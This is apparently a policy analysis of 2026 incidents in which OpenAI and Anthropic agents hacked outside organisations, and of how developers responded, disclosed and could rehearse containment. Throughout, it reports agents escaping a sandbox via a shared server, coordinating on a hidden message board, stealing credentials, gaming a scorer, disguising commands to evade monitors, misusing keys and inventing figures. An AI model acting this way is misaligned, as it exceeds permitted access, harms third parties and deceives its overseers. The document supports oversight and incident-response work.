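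Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It was still a proposal on 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill would extend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers could face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

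Even an intrusion that changed nothing, like the payroll break-in, could lead to a claim if the bill keeps the existing hacking law's definition of loss, which includes a victim's reasonable costs of investigating. That gives developers a reason to secure their tests, but it may also tempt them to keep quiet, because warning the payroll firm would give it evidence for a lawsuit. Congress could reduce that temptation by lowering the penalty for a developer that warns the victim promptly.

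## What did the incidents of 2026 show about response?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government health website, and Anthropic's broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the developers took between about a week and several months to find out.

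### Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a group of isolated virtual machines that weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents could still use one shared server, which supplied them with software packages. They used it first to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandbox.

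Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages on the shared server and reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym test and advise that the test needn't stop |
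| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
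| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories.

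OpenAI had several warnings before this, but different people knew about different parts of the problem. One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The staff on call on 27 June worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. The leaders who dealt with the server failure on 5 July didn't know how significant the message board was.

The decision on 27 June is the easiest to criticise, because the staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing and still let them continue. An agent probing a network during a hacking test may have looked as if it was just doing the test. A written trigger, such as any contact between agents that are supposed to be separate, would have spared the staff from judging this on the spot.

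On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a security flaw and handled it well. They preserved the server's storage, cancelled the agents' credentials, and told the server software's maker about the flaw the next day. But they repaired the server without understanding that the agents were cooperating, and the agents found another way out soon after the tests resumed.

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

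### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Agents kept going for most of the afternoon after the alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what was happening. That alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, and over the next two hours they took control of part of OpenAI's research computing. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents about two hours before the agents reached the secrets. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the first sign that day, some unusual requests to a server, may not have qualified.

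The rule is still an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. On 27 June, staff knew the alarm was genuine and decided it didn't justify stopping. Under the new rule, a genuine alarm of the highest severity is enough to stop the work.

OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the main model and closely related models. On 29 July, they shut down another version they had missed.

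### What Hugging Face did better

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, using AI to sort its security alerts. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and went to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days after the attack ended. In it, the company said it didn't yet know which model was responsible or whether the attack had affected customers' data, and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

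This early, incomplete announcement also helped OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

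When Hugging Face's investigators asked hosted AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Few response plans anticipate this problem. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

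A publication board should count this as a benefit of open weights. A developer of hosted models can offer something similar by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. But a victim loses time if it has to apply for that access during an emergency, so the developer would have to vet likely victims in advance.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped some work that was not directly related to the break-in. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Meanwhile, it moved staff to security and alignment work. It said the delay was costly.

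The pause was partly a response to the hacking abilities that OpenAI expected from Astra, its next model, so the Hugging Face incident alone might not have caused it. It is still good evidence that a large developer can stop valuable training when it wants to. The people on call on 27 June were deciding whether to interrupt a single test, which would have been far less disruptive than pausing training.

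OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had got past a network filter during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI acted within days, and the stop was much broader than what it had ordered in the weeks after the first warnings in May.

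Before the Hugging Face case became public, OpenAI had also suspended staff access to a model trained for long tasks while it worked on new tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, during limited use by staff, had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. So OpenAI could act on a warning once the right people understood it.

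### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website while researching medical spending. The site belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. The times below are Australian.

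| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff see the email |
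| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for the first 54 days, since it found the case only by searching billions of past runs. That delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the agency, which it could have done by telephone.

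OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

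Hugging Face's announcement in July had already shown how to do that. OpenAI's eventual email was also fairly simple. In it, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read some program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or established lasting access. The company could have sent most of this in August and marked anything it was unsure of as provisional.

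The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office knew. Kwon acknowledged that OpenAI should have used more channels. A developer that warns a large organisation should telephone someone with the authority to act and confirm that they have read the message.

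Services Australia had not noticed the break-in on its own, and Kwon agreed that it might never have noticed without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed it. The inquiry heard that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites. The government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

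### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest case was in April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

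Anthropic deserves credit for searching its own records, which nobody outside the company appears to have forced it to do. It announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's first public account. But it could presumably have done the same search in May or June. Developers should check their own records without waiting for a competitor to have an accident.

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident, so either the first review had missed a case or another had happened since. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

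### Why the developers noticed late

Neither company caught these break-ins by watching its agents as they worked. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and only the investigation that followed led to Hugging Face. Later searches of old records revealed the Medicare case and Anthropic's three cases.

OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the early activity and called the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident. Still, some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party without permission, so even a mediocre monitor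 would have had a good chance of catching them.

Responders can't rely on those records completely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to alter the transcripts of their own actions because they believed an automated scorer would read them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the cases they saw were small, but a company should still keep a second set of logs where its agents can't write to it.

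Searching old records is also expensive. In the same period, OpenAI said, either to members of the Australian inquiry or to the public, that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. That number is much larger than the handful of cases that reached the news, but it is unclear from the count how many of the incidents were serious.

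### Who investigated?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Three people from the two organisations spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They took no payment, apart from about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

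The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also improved on OpenAI's (2026) first explanation, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had written on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

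The difference affects which fix would work. Locking away the answers would address the motive that OpenAI first described, but agents that want to deceive a scorer may tamper with logs or the test itself.

The investigators could examine only part of what went wrong. OpenAI set the dates they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Although they learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, they learned very little about why staff let the test continue on 27 June or took so long on 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those decisions.

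OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted they were concerned that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

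A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for incidents above a set severity. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the results.

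The commenter is right that the main weakness is that a company that chooses the dates can leave out its worst decisions, even if it does so for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Waiting for a law would have meant no outside report in August.

Public authorities can make demands that an invited outsider can't. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. In Australia, a senator's request led the government to release the emails, including those that showed its own nine-day delay.

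### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment

OpenAI wrote its rules for public disclosure after outsiders had exposed another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a disclosure framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the framework on 16 September, along with reports on six other cases.

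The framework covers misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that its developer didn't intend. It works roughly like this:

1. Any employee can flag a case and ask for OpenAI to disclose it.
2. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation.
3. Technical staff decide whether to publish a report.
4. A published report explains what happened, what harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it.

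OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of model misalignment. Previously, the company often waited until it had several examples to publish together, or added them to the documents that accompany a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

The most important change is that OpenAI may now publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour. This makes sense for misalignment. Waiting for a fix suits software flaws, but a model's tendency to cheat may never go away completely, so a company could wait indefinitely while other developers' models made the same mistake. A description of cheating is also of little use to attackers.

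Early reports will sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive was, but OpenAI can mark what is uncertain and correct it later. The risk of revealing a security flaw in someone else's system is a better reason to wait. OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for a month when it published the framework, but left it out of the six cases. That was reasonable, because by then it had told Services Australia, whose staff were still checking the flaw. However, OpenAI should have told the agency in August.

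The six cases involved quieter failures. For example, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures used an access key without permission, then invented the figures. Another uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. This seems to be an incident that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery date as 25 May 2026, so the case apparently went unnoticed for about seven months.

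OpenAI discovered at least three of the six misalignment cases on 25 May and published them 114 days later. It took 38 days to publish even the most recent one. The cases give a baseline for judging future reports, but they predate the framework and so don't show whether it works. OpenAI cautioned that the six were individual examples and not a guide to how often misalignment occurs. If a company chooses which cases to publish, readers can't tell whether the problem is growing unless it also releases totals.

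TNW notes that the EU's reporting categories don't clearly cover incidents like the wiki posts, which did no measurable harm. OpenAI's framework can fill that gap, but it is voluntary and the company decides what to release. The framework would be more credible if an outsider could read the cases that staff flagged and OpenAI chose not to publish.

### Were these just badly isolated tests?

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness with test systems. OpenAI gave many agents the same password for a shared server, and connected that server to the internet even though its network was supposed to be isolated. On 19 July, agents exploited a publicly known flaw that nobody had patched on the machine running them. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and Kwon described the Medicare break-in as "not super-sophisticated". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident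 Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this view, companies mainly need to apply security practices that have existed for decades.

Unlike ordinary software, OpenAI's agents looked for a way out. They found several previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned, and divided up the work. Some recognised that they were attacking a third party and continued, while others refused to take part. The behaviour was also concentrated among agents with hopeless tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

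OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That suggests the way a company sets up and instructs its agents can matter a great deal, however well it isolates them. The isolation theory explains the Medicare case especially poorly, because the agent's job seems to have included looking things up online.

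Both explanations are partly right, but they lead to different decisions about restarting. If the sandbox is the whole problem, a company can repair it and carry on, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

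## How well prepared are the companies?

OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its staff let the test continue after the first alarm. A written plan is therefore weak evidence that a company is ready. Outsiders who rate the companies have little other evidence, so their ratings mostly reflect what each company has promised and published.

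### What the ratings measure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

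The study accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its complaint that the frameworks are vague is more serious. Readers often can't predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. For example, a company that promises "appropriate action" against a dangerous model could keep that promise by holding a meeting. Anyone with the records could check a promise to disconnect the model within 30 minutes.

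The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on more than their frameworks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public policies, research, company disclosures and a survey the institute sent to the companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

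Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the remaining category, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so xAI's low grade may be partly due to missing answers rather than bad practice.

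The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which concerns whether companies can keep control of much more powerful systems. Axios reports that the index gave companies credit for their provisions on loss of control, among other efforts. These provisions are the part of the index closest to response planning, but they count for a small part of a company's grade.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards scored five companies from 0 to 5 on six practices, including having a plan to contain a model that tries to defeat its controls. On that practice, OpenAI reportedly scored 3, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0.

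| | Frameworks study | Summer 2026 index | Guidelight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Evidence | Published frameworks | Public material and a survey | Public material only |
| What it scores | 65 criteria for managing risk | 37 indicators of safety in general | Six specific practices |
| Anthropic's result | 34 percent, the highest | Highest overall grade | Reportedly 0 for a containment plan |

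### How Anthropic can come first and score zero

These results are compatible because the two broader assessments score companies on research, testing, governance and openness, and Anthropic can do well on all four without having published a plan for a model that resists control.

Averages also hide such gaps. The index converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. If a containment plan were one of 37 equally weighted indicators, getting an F on it instead of an A+ would lower a company's average by only about 0.12, less than half the difference between an A and an A-. In the frameworks study, one of 65 equally weighted criteria would be worth about 1.5 percentage points. The real weights differ, but a reader who wants to know whether a company could stop a rogue agent needs the score on that question, not the overall rank.

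Guidelight's zero is ambiguous because Guidelight counts only public evidence, so a company with an excellent secret plan would get the same score as one with no plan. This method can also favour a company that has had an accident. OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes of a severe alert became public because the company had to explain what went wrong in July. A developer with a similar rule and no accident might never have disclosed it.

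Guidelight's chief scientist has disclosed owning OpenAI equity, which is a conflict of interest in an assessment that puts OpenAI ahead of two competitors. The conflict doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The assessment uses public documents, so anyone can repeat it, and someone with no stake in the companies should.

None of the three tests whether a plan works. A reviewer can see that a company has named someone to stop a model, but not whether that person would respond when called.

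### Reasons for keeping a plan private

Companies have reasonable grounds for withholding parts of a response plan. At the Seoul summit, they promised to explain publicly how they were carrying out their commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed that they should share more detailed information with trusted parties, such as their own governments.

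The most obvious reason not to publish a plan's triggers is security. Suppose a company investigates any account that sends more than 100 suspicious requests a day. An attacker who knows this could open 50 accounts and send 99 requests a day from each, making 4,950 a day without being investigated. A model might also learn the threshold if the plan ended up in its training data. But some triggers are safe to publish. If any unauthorised login to another organisation's system leads to a shutdown, there is no threshold for an attacker to stay below.

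| Part of the plan | What a company could publish | What it should keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Which job holders may stop a model, and whether someone is always on duty | Names and telephone numbers |
| Triggers | The kinds of event that start the plan | Numerical thresholds and how the monitors work |
| Deadlines | How quickly staff must assess an alarm, stop a model and warn a victim | Which systems would take longest to stop |
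| Rehearsals | Dates, types of scenario, times achieved and how many faults remain | Details of faults that nobody has fixed |
| Restarting | Who must approve it and what evidence they need | Details of the repair that would help an attacker |

The largest American banks already have to write plans for their own collapse, with a public section and a confidential section for regulators. The regulators publish letters describing serious shortcomings in the plans. An AI company could write a similar plan, although it would need an outside body with the skill to read the confidential section.

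Companies may also keep their plans private because they want flexibility. No plan can anticipate every incident, and staff who follow a published procedure too closely might do the wrong thing. This is a good reason to let the incident commander depart from the plan, but a weak reason to keep the plan secret. The company could publish a rule that the commander may depart from any step if they record why. Reviewers could then see how often this happened and whether the reasons were good.

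Legal liability gives companies a good reason to avoid specific commitments about incident response. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about its practices, and it has brought many cases over broken promises about privacy and data security. If a company promises to stop a dangerous model within 30 minutes and takes three hours, its opponents have a simple case against it, so its lawyers will prefer a promise to respond "promptly".

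That helps explain the vagueness that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises. Laws that punish companies for breaking their own commitments can make this vagueness worse. California requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents and can fine them for not following their own frameworks, so a developer there can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less. A regulator could counter this by setting minimum requirements for these frameworks, such as a maximum time for assessing a severe alarm.

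Companies can also publish drill results instead of promises. Unlike a promise, a true statement such as "On 3 March, staff took 46 minutes to stop the model" can't be broken later. A poor result could still hurt the company in court after a real accident, because it would show that managers knew about the weakness. Since 2005, American law has generally protected reports on medical errors from use in lawsuits when hospitals send them to approved safety organisations. Similar protection for AI drills would encourage companies to share bad results with a regulator, though the public would learn less.

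### What is known about rehearsals

In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through different scenarios, according to NDTV. The scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", the spokesperson said. The reported statement includes no dates, times or results, and it doesn't indicate whether anyone practises stopping a real system.

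Most of the planning in that account concerns what happens after a disaster. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately discussing how the public and politicians would react if, for example, a cyberattack disrupted banks, the internet, electricity or water supplies. Several industry insiders thought a major incident could happen within six to twelve months. The companies didn't expect new regulation under current conditions, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians might consider after a catastrophe.

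Companies are sensible to prepare for hard questions, but doing so mainly protects the company. A company could be thoroughly prepared for them even if its engineers couldn't find every running copy of a model. This preparation could also divert staff who should be improving containment to work on the political response.

One scenario was a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, which had already happened at OpenAI in July. Another was someone finding a new way to misuse an existing model. NDTV mentions a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, with reported breaches at two banks. The security company CrowdStrike said a hacker from China had allegedly used several AI tools, some of them Chinese models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers. The hacker also reportedly asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell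 the data.

Anthropic may therefore have seen only the end of the crime. An exercise based on this case should give Anthropic's team a few odd questions about selling data and see whether they think to warn a bank. Describing the whole attack at the start would remove the hardest part of the exercise, which is recognising from those questions that an attack may have happened.

Governments have organised some joint exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024, one in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia and one in September hosted by Scale AI in San Francisco. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on what information companies should share during an incident. The playbook is useful for coordination, but it doesn't rate how well any company performed.

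### What a rehearsal would have to measure

A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident, can reveal that two people both think they are in charge, but not how long a stop order takes to work. To measure that, a company needs to run a harmless simulation of an incident on its real systems without warning the people on duty.

Suppose a company is running 60 copies of a model. An outside referee simulates an escape by setting up one copy to contact a server the referee controls, and records what happens.

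| Minutes after first contact | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 31 | The analyst on duty reads it |
| 44 | The incident commander orders all copies to stop |
| 50 | 57 copies have stopped |
| 190 | Engineers find and stop the last three, on a server missing from the company's list |

The company could truthfully announce that its staff stopped 95 percent of copies within six minutes of the order. But the 190-minute figure matters more, because the three missing copies could have been the dangerous ones. OpenAI had this problem in July, when its shutdown missed a version of the model. A useful result therefore includes the time from the first sign of trouble until the last copy was stopped, and the name of whoever compiled the list of copies that the company checked against.

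The referee should also include false alarms. Otherwise a team could pass every drill by immediately stopping everything, which it might be unwilling to do on an ordinary working day with a deadline approaching. Some alarms should be ambiguous, like the one at OpenAI on 27 June. Drill records should include the team's reasons for stopping or carrying on, since a lucky guess is weak evidence of how the team would handle the next incident.

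Other parts of the response need their own measurements. The referee could ask the team to warn an imaginary victim and time how long the team takes to reach someone who can act. Engineers could try to restore the system from saved evidence and check whether the logs are complete. If a drill exposes a fault, the company should repeat the drill after the repair, because closing a ticket doesn't prove that the repair works.

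A few successful drills aren't much evidence. If a team would fail a fraction *f* of incidents, and the drills resemble those incidents and are independent of each other, then:

chance of passing *n* drills in a row = (1 − *f*)^*n*

A team that would fail four incidents in ten still has a 13 percent chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row. A team that would fail one in ten would have to run 29 drills before its chance of passing them all fell below 5 percent.

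Nuclear regulators deal with this partly by counting many small tasks. For each American nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes how often staff correctly classified an emergency, notified the authorities and recommended protective measures on time. The figure covers two years of drills and real events, and a plant that falls below 90 percent gets closer scrutiny.

An AI company could collect similar figures for the mechanical parts of its plan. If it tested a stop order on a few machines every week, it would reach 29 tests in under seven months. Difficult judgments are much harder to test in quantity, because each test needs a new scenario and staff soon learn to recognise the organisers' tricks. The company would learn more about those judgments by having someone who wasn't involved review its real alarms, including those that staff dismissed, and assess whether staff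 should have stopped the model.
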